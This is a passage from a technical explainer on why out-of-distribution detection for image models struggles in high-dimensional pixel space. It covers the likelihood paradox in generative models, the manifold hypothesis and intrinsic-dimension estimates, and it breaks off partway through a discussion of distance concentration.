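# Why high-dimensional image spaces defeat many out-of-distribution detection methods

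## Detecting unfamiliar images, and the failure that needs explaining

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source from a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. The task matters because an ordinary image classifier cannot reject an input. It divides a total probability of one among a fixed list of classes, so a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle will return one of those ten for a photograph of a house number, sometimes with high confidence.

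Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, but conditions keep changing after its release. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a traffic-sign detector built for the European market that is shown a Chinese sign, and a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The Chinese sign belongs to a class the detector has no label for, while the night images show familiar objects under unfamiliar lighting. Either can make the model's output worthless. An out-of-distribution (OOD) alert can call in a human operator or switch the system to a safe fallback, and engineers can use the alerts to decide what data to collect.

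One way to detect unfamiliar images is to collect examples of them and train a second classifier to separate them from familiar ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, object that this requires specifying the unfamiliar data in advance, which is a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, such as medical seizures, or created by an adversary. They also consider the demanding case of an online service that must judge a single input from an anonymous user. Detectors that need only in-distribution data are therefore appealing.

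### Scores and thresholds

Such a detector computes one number for each input, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a stranger image. The developer scores a few thousand in-distribution images that the model did not train on and sets the threshold at the value that 95 percent of them stay below. The system flags everything above the threshold, so about five percent of normal images will set off a false alarm. The number of OOD images it catches depends on how well their scores separate from the in-distribution scores, which the developer cannot determine from in-distribution data. Hodge and colleagues recommend that safety requirements specify a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, since nobody can check a demand for "a robust OOD detector".

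Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Values far below 0.5 also occur. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the detector ranks the in-distribution image as more unusual in 97% of such pairs, so its scores separate the two sets, but in the wrong direction.

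One family of scores uses probability density, which is probability per unit of volume at a point. The idea goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which treated novel inputs as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) restates the rule, which is to estimate the density p(x) of the training data and accept an input x only if p(x) is greater than a chosen cut-off λ. A typical choice of λ makes the accepted region hold 95 percent of the probability.

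Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, for example from the nearest training image, without estimating a density. They flag inputs that lie too far away. In raw pixels the measure is usually Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two images' corresponding values. Hodge and colleagues group density and distance methods as unsupervised techniques, and warn that these often scale badly to large or high-dimensional data.

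### Images as points in a space

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. A 512 by 512 RGB image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so its list has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 entries. We can treat these entries as the coordinates of a single point in pixel space, which has one axis for each entry. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, written d. With the usual 8 bits per value, each coordinate takes one of 256 levels, so there are 256^786,432 possible images, or about 10^1,893,917.

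Nearly all of those images look like static, and recognisable pictures occupy only a very small region. Even a billion training photographs leave almost every part of the space without an example, so nobody can estimate a density there by counting. A density score for images therefore depends on a model that extrapolates from the training images to everything else, and far from the training data its values depend as much on the model's design as on the data.

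The standard experiments use smaller images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street scenes. Both use 32 by 32 colour images, so d is 3,072, which is 1/256 of its value in the 512 by 512 case. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (thumbnails of clothing) use 28 by 28 grey images, so d is 784. Even the 784-dimensional space contains about 10^1,888 possible images.

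### How a model assigns a likelihood to an image

The likelihood of an image is the density that a trained model assigns to it. A normalizing flow is a generative model that computes this number exactly. It consists of an invertible function f, built from neural-network layers, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the lists produced from training images resemble draws from a simple distribution p_Z, typically a standard Gaussian, which is independent bell-curve noise in every coordinate. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log-likelihood:

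log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of the noise pattern z that f turns x into. The second term corrects for how much f stretches space around x. The matrix ∂f/∂x, called the Jacobian, contains the partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f enlarges a small volume around x. If f triples that volume, the probability inside a tiny box around x is spread over a box three times as large, so the density at x must be three times the density at z. An image can therefore have a high likelihood because f maps it near the centre of the Gaussian, or because f stretches space strongly around it. Training maximises the average of log p(x) over the training images. To generate a new image, one draws random noise z and runs f backwards.

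Diffusion models provide a likelihood less directly. During training, noise gradually swamps each image, and a network learns to remove it. This teaches the network the gradient of the log density at each noise level, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image raises its density fastest. Generation starts from pure noise and uses these gradients to work back to an image. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that one can also treat a diffusion model as a continuous kind of flow, for which a similar change-of-variables formula holds.

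The early experiments also used two other kinds of model. PixelCNN is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a probability for each pixel value from the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. A VAE typically gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.

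Likelihoods in thousands of dimensions are unwieldy, so papers report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

A lower number of bits per dimension means a higher likelihood. Pixel values are whole numbers, but a density needs a continuous scale, so modellers add a little random noise to each value during training. If one pixel step counts as one unit of length, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 8-bit images would score exactly 8. Dividing by the number of dimensions, d, makes large differences in likelihood look small. On a 32 by 32 colour image, a gap of one bit per dimension is a likelihood ratio of 2^3,072. On a 512 by 512 colour image, a gap of a hundredth of a bit per dimension is a ratio of about 2^7,864.

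Bishop's rule seemed well founded. A density must integrate to one over the whole space, so training that raises it on one kind of image must lower it somewhere else. By 2018, flows and autoregressive models could compute likelihoods for realistic images, so researchers could test the rule properly.

### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained separate models on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST using Glow, a normalizing flow from the same year. They then computed each model's likelihoods for test images from its own dataset and for images of the same size from another dataset. Their Glow was small enough to fit on one GPU but still competent, with 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35 for the original. They expected images from the other dataset to get lower likelihoods. The table gives the averages.

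| Training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension (lower = more likely) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant grey (every value 128) | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
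| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | Constant black (every value 0) | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Random noise | 8.686 |

The model assigns house numbers a higher average likelihood than the CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, that difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10^994. House numbers also score higher than the training photographs. Histograms show the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods shifted upwards, so a few odd images do not account for the averages. A blank grey square has the highest likelihood of any input in the CIFAR-10 rows. Random noise, at nearly 16 bits per dimension, is the only unfamiliar input that receives the low likelihood Bishop's rule requires.

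Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data (such as a new animal class), from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it (such as digits or noise). House numbers are far-OOD for a model trained on images of animals and trucks, and no person would confuse the two, so this should have been an easy case.

The reversal also appeared beyond the original two pairs of datasets. Glow models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, both gave SVHN higher likelihoods than their own training data. The ImageNet model also gave modestly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a sister set with a hundred classes) than to ImageNet. PixelCNN and the VAE showed the reversal on both original pairs. These models compute likelihood in quite different ways, so a defect peculiar to flows is an unlikely explanation.

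Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of five independently trained flows, which barely changed the gap. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout. They then split the likelihood into its two terms. The Gaussian term correctly scored SVHN slightly below CIFAR-10, but the stretching term more than made up the difference. The stretching term alone doesn't explain the gap, though, because SVHN still had higher likelihoods when they rebuilt Glow to stretch space equally for every image. They attributed the gap to SVHN's pixel values, which have nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10's but a smaller variance.

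The effect runs in only one direction. A flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, and a flow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihoods, so the density rule works when the roles are exchanged. The SVHN figures suggest why. SVHN test images score 2.057 bits per dimension under the flow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under the flow trained on CIFAR-10, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. Training on house numbers therefore makes them more likely by only a third of a bit per dimension, while the two datasets differ by 1.4 bits when each has its own flow. House numbers get high likelihoods from both flows, so a likelihood threshold mostly separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, whichever dataset the flow was trained on.

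Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal, also with Glow, and reported it in an early version of the paper they later extended with Alexander Alemi. In that paper, the AUROC on SVHN is 0.075. The same flow reached 0.756 on celebrity faces, 0.938 on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32, and 1 on random noise. Flipping the score, so that a high likelihood counts as the warning sign, would improve detection on SVHN but make it fail on the other three.

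Later work has confirmed the main result and weakened a secondary one. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) used a different flow, ResFlow, and obtained an AUROC of 0.0256 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.9967 with the two datasets swapped. When trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, the flow scored 0.0163. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, however, it scored 0.8797, a serviceable result. They had resized the images to 32 by 32 and copied the grey values into three colour channels, so the set-up was not quite that of 2018, but a VAE tested by Choi and colleagues had also failed only mildly on this pair, at 0.423. The FashionMNIST–MNIST result depends more on the model than the CIFAR-10–SVHN result does, so the CIFAR-10–SVHN pair is the better test of any explanation.

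A similar pattern appears even within the models' own dataset. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under Glow, two autoregressive models and a diffusion model. In all four, smooth, plain images had the highest estimated densities and busy, textured ones the lowest. The problem is now called the likelihood paradox, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes it as limiting the reliability of likelihood scores, which remain a central approach to detection without labels.

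### A puzzle in two parts

The models assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar images but never generate them, and both facts need explaining. Samples from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 look more or less like CIFAR-10 photographs, and none show house numbers or grey squares. Kamkari and colleagues considered these facts together and also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images. Sampling follows the model's own probabilities, so if high density meant high probability, house numbers would appear often.

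Researchers have offered five main explanations for failures of this kind. In a space with so many dimensions, distances between points may all be nearly equal, so a distance score would barely separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Density scores may fail because the density at a point can be high even when the probability of landing near it is tiny. On a geometric account, simple images lie on low-dimensional surfaces, around which a model can assign very high density within a tiny volume. Other researchers attribute the failures to the models, which they think learn local texture and correlations between neighbouring pixels that house numbers share with photographs. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a density threshold is the wrong test even when the true density is known exactly.

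## Where real images lie in pixel space

Researchers who disagree about the likelihood paradox agree that real images fill only a minute part of pixel space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly chooses every pixel value at random and practically never produces a result that a person would accept as a natural image.

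Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) plots the values of two adjacent pixels against each other for 100 random CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale. The points cluster along the diagonal, where the two values are equal. Random pixels almost never produce even a weak version of this pattern. In one colour channel of a 512 by 512 image, the probability that every value in a random row lies within 32 levels of the value to its left is below 1 in 10^304, because at most 65 of the 256 levels qualify at each of the 511 steps. The whole image has 1,536 such rows across its three colour channels.

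Photographs are also compressible because their pixels are predictable, and this limits how many photographs there can be. A raw 512 by 512 RGB image takes up 6,291,456 bits. A lossless file format can cut that at least in half for fewer than one in 10^946,000 of all possible images, because each image needs a different file and there are too few files that short. Halving is a modest target for photographs. The small Glow model that scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 implies a lossless code of roughly that many bits per pixel value, compared with 8 in raw form.

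Scenes also have far fewer causes of variation than images have pixels. If a camera moves in a circle around a cup, the photographs change smoothly with a single quantity, the camera's angle, so they trace a closed curve through the 786,432-dimensional space. Raising and lowering a lamp adds a second quantity, and the curve becomes a surface. Changing the cup's shape adds further dimensions. The surface bends, because the point halfway along a straight line between two photographs from different angles is a double exposure, which doesn't match the view from any angle.

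### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue inside a larger space. Its intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. The manifold hypothesis is that images lie on or near a manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far smaller than the ambient dimension d. Theorists often use a strict version. For example, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) assume in *When Scores Learn Geometry* that all the probability lies exactly on a smooth manifold of finite extent with no edges. Such a manifold has zero volume in pixel space, just as a curve in a plane has zero area.

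The observations above support the hypothesis. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues add that one can always imagine deforming a natural image slightly to get another natural image, which is the smoothness a manifold requires. Generative models can also produce convincing images from far fewer numbers than the images have pixel values.

The amount of data that learning requires also suggests, on theoretical grounds, that real images have low dimension. By one standard measure, which Vandermeulen and colleagues cite, the gap between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m) when the data have m dimensions. Halving the gap therefore takes 2^m times as many points. If CIFAR-10 images varied in all 3,072 dimensions, the factor would be about 10^925. With 26 dimensions it would be 67 million, which is still very large but far more manageable. Generative models learn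 from ordinary collections of images, so the images must have some structure that makes the problem easier, and low dimension is an obvious candidate.

Vandermeulen and colleagues propose that images are learnable because each pixel depends mainly on its surroundings. They offer this idea as an addition to the manifold hypothesis. When they plotted two pixels that lie far apart, the points scattered widely. Two independent quantities fill a rectangle instead of gathering along a curve, so a picture with many unrelated parts should have many dimensions. In images where a neighbouring pixel was close to its median value, a given pixel was almost independent of one four columns away. If images have this structure, the error of a neural density estimator shrinks at about n^(−1/(4+r)), where n is the number of training images and r is the size of the largest group of pixels that all depend directly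 on one another. The rate does not depend on the ambient dimension. This weakens the theoretical argument for the manifold hypothesis, since models could learn images well even if the images had a high intrinsic dimension.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Measurements also support the hypothesis, and most of them use the distances between images in a data set. If the data lie evenly on a surface, doubling the radius of a small circle around one point quadruples the number of points inside. On a curve the number doubles, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^m.

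An estimator uses this rule to infer the dimension from how quickly distances grow from an image's nearest neighbour to its second nearest and so on. In m dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour grows roughly as k^(1/m), so slower growth indicates a higher dimension. The 20th neighbour is about 20 times as far away as the first on a curve, 4.5 times as far on a surface, 1.35 times as far in 10 dimensions and only 1.08 times as far in 40.

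Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into a formula for the dimension near an image x:

m(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) × Σ ln( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1), with the sum over j from 1 to k−1

Here T_j(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours the user chooses to consider. The expression in brackets is the average logarithm of the ratio between the k-th neighbour's distance and each closer neighbour's distance. The dimension estimate for a whole data set is the reciprocal of this expression's average over all the images.

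Another estimator of dimension uses only the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−m), where m is the dimension. The second neighbour is more than 10 percent farther away than the first in 83 percent of cases on a two-dimensional surface, but in only about 2 percent of cases in 40 dimensions.

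Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) published the best-known measurements in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They applied Levina and Bickel's formula to seven image collections, and the table shows the results for four of them. The estimates rise with k, so each range runs from the estimate at k = 3 to the estimate at k = 20.

| Data set | Values per image (d) | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
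|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The four data sets rank in the same order for every k, and the estimate for house numbers is always lower than the one for CIFAR-10 photographs. *MGPO* (2026), which presents a method for condensing large image collections, still uses the ImageNet estimate of 26 to 43 as its working range. Estimates for narrower collections can be far smaller. *3L-D* (2026) reports values between 2 and 3 for the daylight images in a data set built for research on low-light photography.

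Pope and colleagues also tested the estimator on images whose dimension they could control. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of random numbers, in this case 128, into an image. When they fixed all but ten of the numbers at zero, the GAN's pictures of basenji dogs could have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled near ten. When all 128 were free, a sample of 10,000 images gave estimates of only 20 to 32. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, similarly got an estimate of 22 from 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers made by a GAN that takes 120 numbers. These tests are not conclusive, because 128 and 120 are only upper limits on the dimension and the GANs may make little use of some inputs.

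Pope and colleagues avoided this weakness in another experiment. They added random noise with a known number of independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, so the true dimension had to be at least that number. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, the estimates were between 136 and 197. With 256, the estimate at k = 5 rose only from 21 to 27.6. An estimate in the twenties is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds.

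The estimates run low because the formula assumes that an image's neighbours are close to it. If n points are spread through m dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is roughly n^(−1/m) times the width of the data set. For 10,000 points on a two-dimensional surface, that is one percent of the width. In 128 dimensions it is 93 percent. The "neighbourhood" then includes most of the data and reaches its edges, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than it should, which lowers the estimated dimension. The estimate also misses directions in which images vary only slightly, because they vary much more in others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* therefore treats finite-sample estimates as lower bounds.

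Estimates also vary by method. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 21 with Levina and Bickel's formula at k = 5, 96 with a variant that corrects for curvature and uneven density, 11 with the two-neighbour method, and 7 with a method based on distances along a network of neighbours. The two-neighbour method even gave MNIST digits a higher dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs. Pope and colleagues preferred the first formula because the other three failed to recover the known dimension of the ten-input dog images. Mathematical guarantees have been of little help so far. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) tested an estimator on simulated points from an ordinary two-dimensional sphere in eight-dimensional space, and all 200 error bounds it calculated were too loose to rule anything out.

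The measurements show that photographs in a data set are arranged very differently from random points, and that some collections are simpler than others. The estimate of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet is better read as a lower bound, and does not establish that the true number is about 40.

### Pieces with different dimensions

Brown and colleagues proposed that images lie on a union of manifolds, meaning several separate pieces that may each have a different dimension. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and they doubted that even MNIST images fit that description, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1.

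One test of whether real images lie in separate pieces of pixel space relies on a limitation of many generative models. A flow, a VAE or a GAN passes random noise through a continuous function. The noise comes from one connected region, and a continuous function keeps a connected region connected, so the possible outputs also form one connected region. If real images lie in separate pieces, such a model must place some probability on the space between them. Training a separate model on each class should then produce better images than training one model on all classes.

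Brown and colleagues kept the total computation equal and compared results using Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). For one type of autoencoder, separate models improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the images at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the benefit did not come from having more models. On SVHN, however, random groups did at least as well as classes. On CIFAR-100, separate models did worse, which they attributed to too few images per class.

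Brown and colleagues then estimated a dimension for each class with Levina and Bickel's formula. In every data set except SVHN, the estimates differed widely between classes, and by much more than between random samples of the same class. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites these results as evidence for a union of manifolds. The boundaries between the manifolds are uncertain, though. Brown and colleagues accept that some classes may overlap, such as 1s and 7s, and that the dimension may vary within a single connected piece of the data.

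Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that the dimension of image data varies, even between neighbouring images. Their simplest example is a set of 50,000 small greyscale pictures of a rectangle and a disk. One number controls the rectangle's size and position, and another controls the disk's, so the pictures generally form a surface. But when the disk covers the rectangle, changing the rectangle's number leaves the picture unchanged, and the surface collapses into a curve. Wang and Wang estimate that 27 percent of the pictures lie on or near such curves.

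Real photographs lose and gain dimensions in similar ways. One object may hide another, or lie partly outside the frame. A portrait may include a beard, which can vary in ways that a bare chin can't. Deep shadow hides the details of a scene, and a distant school bus may take up only a few yellow pixels. Sometimes a direction of variation almost disappears. For example, when only the tip of the setting sun is visible, changing the sun's size barely changes the picture.

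Wang and Wang therefore suggest that images lie on CW complexes, which are shapes made by joining pieces of different dimensions along their boundaries. In a solid cube, for example, the three-dimensional interior meets two-dimensional faces, which meet at one-dimensional edges and at corners. To test this on real images, they measured how much local dimension estimates vary within a class, scaled so that data sampled evenly from a single manifold should give an index of about 1. Random points on ellipsoids did give about 1, even in samples as small as the real classes. The rectangle-and-disk pictures gave 17.25 with k = 100, and every class they tested from MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet scored well above 1. Very uneven density on a single manifold might also raise the index, because the formula assumes that density is constant within each neighbourhood. The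 result is therefore stronger evidence against a smooth, evenly covered manifold than for any particular alternative.

### Density and dimension around individual photographs

Neighbour-based estimates can describe images only at the scale of the large gaps between photographs in a data set. With a generative model, researchers can study the surroundings of a single image at much smaller scales. For their conference paper *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025, revised January 2026), Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli trained such a model on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

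An ordinary diffusion model learns the gradient of the log density, which is not enough to compare distant images reliably. If two clusters of images have almost no data between them, the gradients inside each cluster are not enough to determine which cluster has the higher density. Adding noise spreads the clusters until they merge, so tracking how the density changes with the noise level makes it possible to recover their relative densities. Guth and colleagues train a network that takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns the log density directly. They train the network's gradient with respect to the pixels to point in the direction that removes noise, and its rate of change with respect to the noise level to match a known formula. The distribution is nearly Gaussian at the highest noise level, which fixes the absolute scale of the density.

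In a test with a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, this method recovered the true density, but training on the pixel gradient alone did not. On colour ImageNet pictures, the model scored 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 3.81 for the original Glow and 2.99 for TarFlow, a recent normalizing flow. Guth and colleagues warn that differences in image preparation and calculation can shift such scores by half a bit or more.

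They then analysed a greyscale version of the data, where d is 4,096. The average log density corresponds to 4.20 bits per dimension, or about 10^5,180 images out of roughly 10^9,860 possible ones. By this estimate, only one in about 10^4,680 possible pictures is a plausible ImageNet photograph, but there are still far too many such photographs for any data set to cover. The figure of 10^5,180 is the number of equally likely images that would have the same average log probability, not a count of a set with a sharp boundary.

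The highest and lowest densities among the 50,000 test images differ by a factor of about 10^14,000. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds have the highest densities and pictures with dense texture have the lowest, which matches the ordering that Lu and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. A constant grey image had a higher density than all the example photographs, and random noise had a lower density than any of them. Increasing an image's contrast lowered its density, while changing its brightness had little effect.

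This range is surprising because simple models of high-dimensional data predict concentration. If an image's log density were a sum of many nearly independent contributions, the high and low ones would largely cancel out, and almost all images would have nearly the same log density. Guth and colleagues found no such concentration in ImageNet, where log densities closely follow a Gumbel distribution, which usually describes the largest of many random values instead of their sum. The distributions for CelebA and CIFAR-10 were similarly skewed. Guth and colleagues have no full explanation for this, but they point out that if images with such different densities all turn up in a sample of 50,000, those with low density must occupy a vastly larger region, which almost exactly compensates for their lower density.

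Guth and colleagues also measured the local dimension around each image, using the error that remains after denoising. Take an image x, add independent noise of variance t to every pixel to get y, and let x̂(y) be the best possible reconstruction of x from y. Then

effective dimension of x at scale t = (average of ‖x − x̂(y)‖²) / t

To see why this counts dimensions, suppose that the images near x form a flat sheet with m dimensions. The noise adds an average squared error of t in each of the d directions. The best denoiser can remove noise that pushes the picture off the sheet, because no real image lies there, but not noise along the sheet, which turns x into another plausible image. The remaining error is m × t, and dividing by t gives m. If the remaining error for a 64 by 64 greyscale picture were 300t, its effective dimension would be 300 out of a possible 4,096.

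The estimated dimension depends on the noise level because a shape can look different at different scales. A long ribbon looks two-dimensional at scales smaller than its width, one-dimensional from farther away, and like a point from farther still. The apparent dimension of a tightly coiled thread increases at first, from one up close to two when the gaps between its coils are too small to see.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Guth and colleagues found almost the full range of effective dimensions, from low to nearly 4,096, at noise variances between 10^−9 and 10^−2. High-density images had low-dimensional surroundings even at fairly small scales, while low-density images had nearly full-dimensional surroundings even at fairly large ones. Detectors can use these differences, and Kamkari and colleagues built one that combines local dimension with likelihood.

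Guth and colleagues checked whether the densities depend on the particular training images by training two models on separate halves of the data. With small samples, the two models assigned very different densities to the same image, but with 100,000 images each, their densities nearly matched for every image. High-density images required the most training data to reach this match.

The check shows that the densities are reproducible, but they could still be wrong, because two models with the same design could share the same bias. Guth and colleagues also have no theoretical guarantee that their training method recovers the true density. The dimension estimates are limited at small scales, because pixel values come in steps of 1/256 and the data therefore hold little information about structure at noise variances below about 10^−5. The model also assigns some density to every point in pixel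 space, which forces the effective dimension up to 4,096 as the noise approaches zero. The most informative results are therefore at noise variances between 10^−5 and 10^−2, where the typical noise is between about one and 26 grey levels.

These results help explain why Pope and colleagues found only a few dozen dimensions. Their estimates use the distances between neighbouring photographs, which are large, and effective dimension falls towards zero at large scales. Small samples lower the estimates further. Both kinds of measurement can therefore be informative, but neither gives a single dimension for natural images. Guth and colleagues add that the dimensions they found are too high to explain how models learn from so little data, which suggests that images have further structure nobody has yet described.

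Their model also casts doubt on the idea that real images occupy separate pieces of pixel space. Since lowering the contrast raises the density, one can fade any photograph to plain grey and then fade in a different one without passing through a low-density region. Brown and colleagues' classes may still be separate in practice, because data sets contain few photographs faded almost to grey. So whether the pieces are separate depends on whether such pictures count as real images.

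### Why the numbers do not transfer to larger images

The volume estimate can't be extended to a 512 by 512 RGB image by keeping 4.20 bits per dimension and raising d to 786,432, because the bits per dimension depend on the kind of image. In Guth and colleagues' results at 64 by 64 pixels, changing from greyscale to colour lowers the score from 4.20 to 3.36 bits per dimension. Over the 12,288 values of the colour image, that difference changes the estimated number of images by a factor of about 10^3,100. The same error per dimension on a 512 by 512 RGB image would change the estimate by a factor of nearly 10^199,000.

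Higher resolution should change the figure again, because pixels closer together in a scene are easier to predict from each other. The method of shrinking the images also matters. Two versions of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels differ by about 0.3 bits per dimension because the images in one were smoothed before they were shrunk. The compression argument still shows that the fraction is tiny for large photographs, but it gives only an upper limit.

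### No formula and no known boundary

Nobody has a formula that determines whether a given point in pixel space is a real image. Checking whether a neural network trained on photographs can compress and accurately rebuild the image is an alternative, but it can fail. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that a network that rebuilds every point on a manifold perfectly may also rebuild some points off it. *Manifold Hypothesis* presents recognisable reconstructions of MNIST digits but doesn't treat them as proof that the digits lie on a manifold.

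The set of real images may not have a sharp edge. A photograph with slight sensor noise is still a photograph, and as the noise increases there is no obvious level at which it stops being one. Near any such edge, the number of directions in which an image can change and stay in the set depends on the image, the scale and the estimation method. Classifiers do not define this edge, because *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* found that the regions they associate with a class have far more dimensions than the corresponding sets of natural images.

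An OOD detector for CIFAR-10 has to separate CIFAR-10 images from other real images, such as photographs of house numbers. Those photographs also have strongly correlated neighbouring pixels and few causes of variation. Knowing that real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space is therefore not enough to locate the even smaller part that CIFAR-10 images occupy.

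## The view that distance stops being informative in high dimensions

A distance score needs only the training images, not a description of the region that CIFAR-10 images occupy. The argument against such scores is that in high dimensions a new image has no close neighbours in any training set and is almost equally far from every training image. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, apply this argument to OOD detection and write that the field has paid it little attention.

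### Too few examples to cover the space

The mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the phrase "curse of dimensionality" around 1961 to describe how quickly some problems grow as their number of variables increases. For example, suppose we divide each axis of a space into ten intervals and want one example in every cell of the resulting grid. Two axes require 100 examples, and a hundred axes require 10^100. A billion images would cover only nine axes. Even with just two intervals per axis, dark and light, the space of 512 by 512 RGB images has about 10^236,740 cells.

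Neighbourhoods grow with dimension for the same reason. Ghosal and colleagues consider 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.9958 to contain ten of the points on average, since 0.9958^2,048 is roughly 10/50,000. In 786,432 dimensions, the sides must be about 0.99999, so a neighbourhood of ten points covers almost the full range of every pixel value.

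Ghosal and colleagues also analyse how this could weaken a detector. The distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour among N training points can be used to estimate the density there, and a detector needs these estimates to differ between familiar and unfamiliar points. They prove that the estimated gap is at least the true gap minus an error of order (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2), where m is the number of dimensions. With k = 10 and N = 50,000, the first term is 0.43 in 10 dimensions and 0.997 in 3,072. The guarantee therefore weakens in high dimensions, but it is only a lower bound, so the estimated gap may still be large.

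### Why distances become nearly equal

Sparse data would matter less if the nearest example were still much closer than the rest. Four database researchers, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that under a broad condition it is not. Take a fixed number of random data points and an independent query point. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let D_min and D_max be the distances to the nearest and farthest ones. Suppose that for some constant p > 0

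Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0 as the dimension d grows.

Then for any ε > 0, however small, the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε) × D_min approaches 1.

The quantity in the condition, the relative variance, measures how much the distances vary compared with their average size. If the relative variance approaches 0, each D^p divided by its average approaches 1. The smallest and largest of a fixed number of such ratios must then also approach 1, and so must D_max / D_min.

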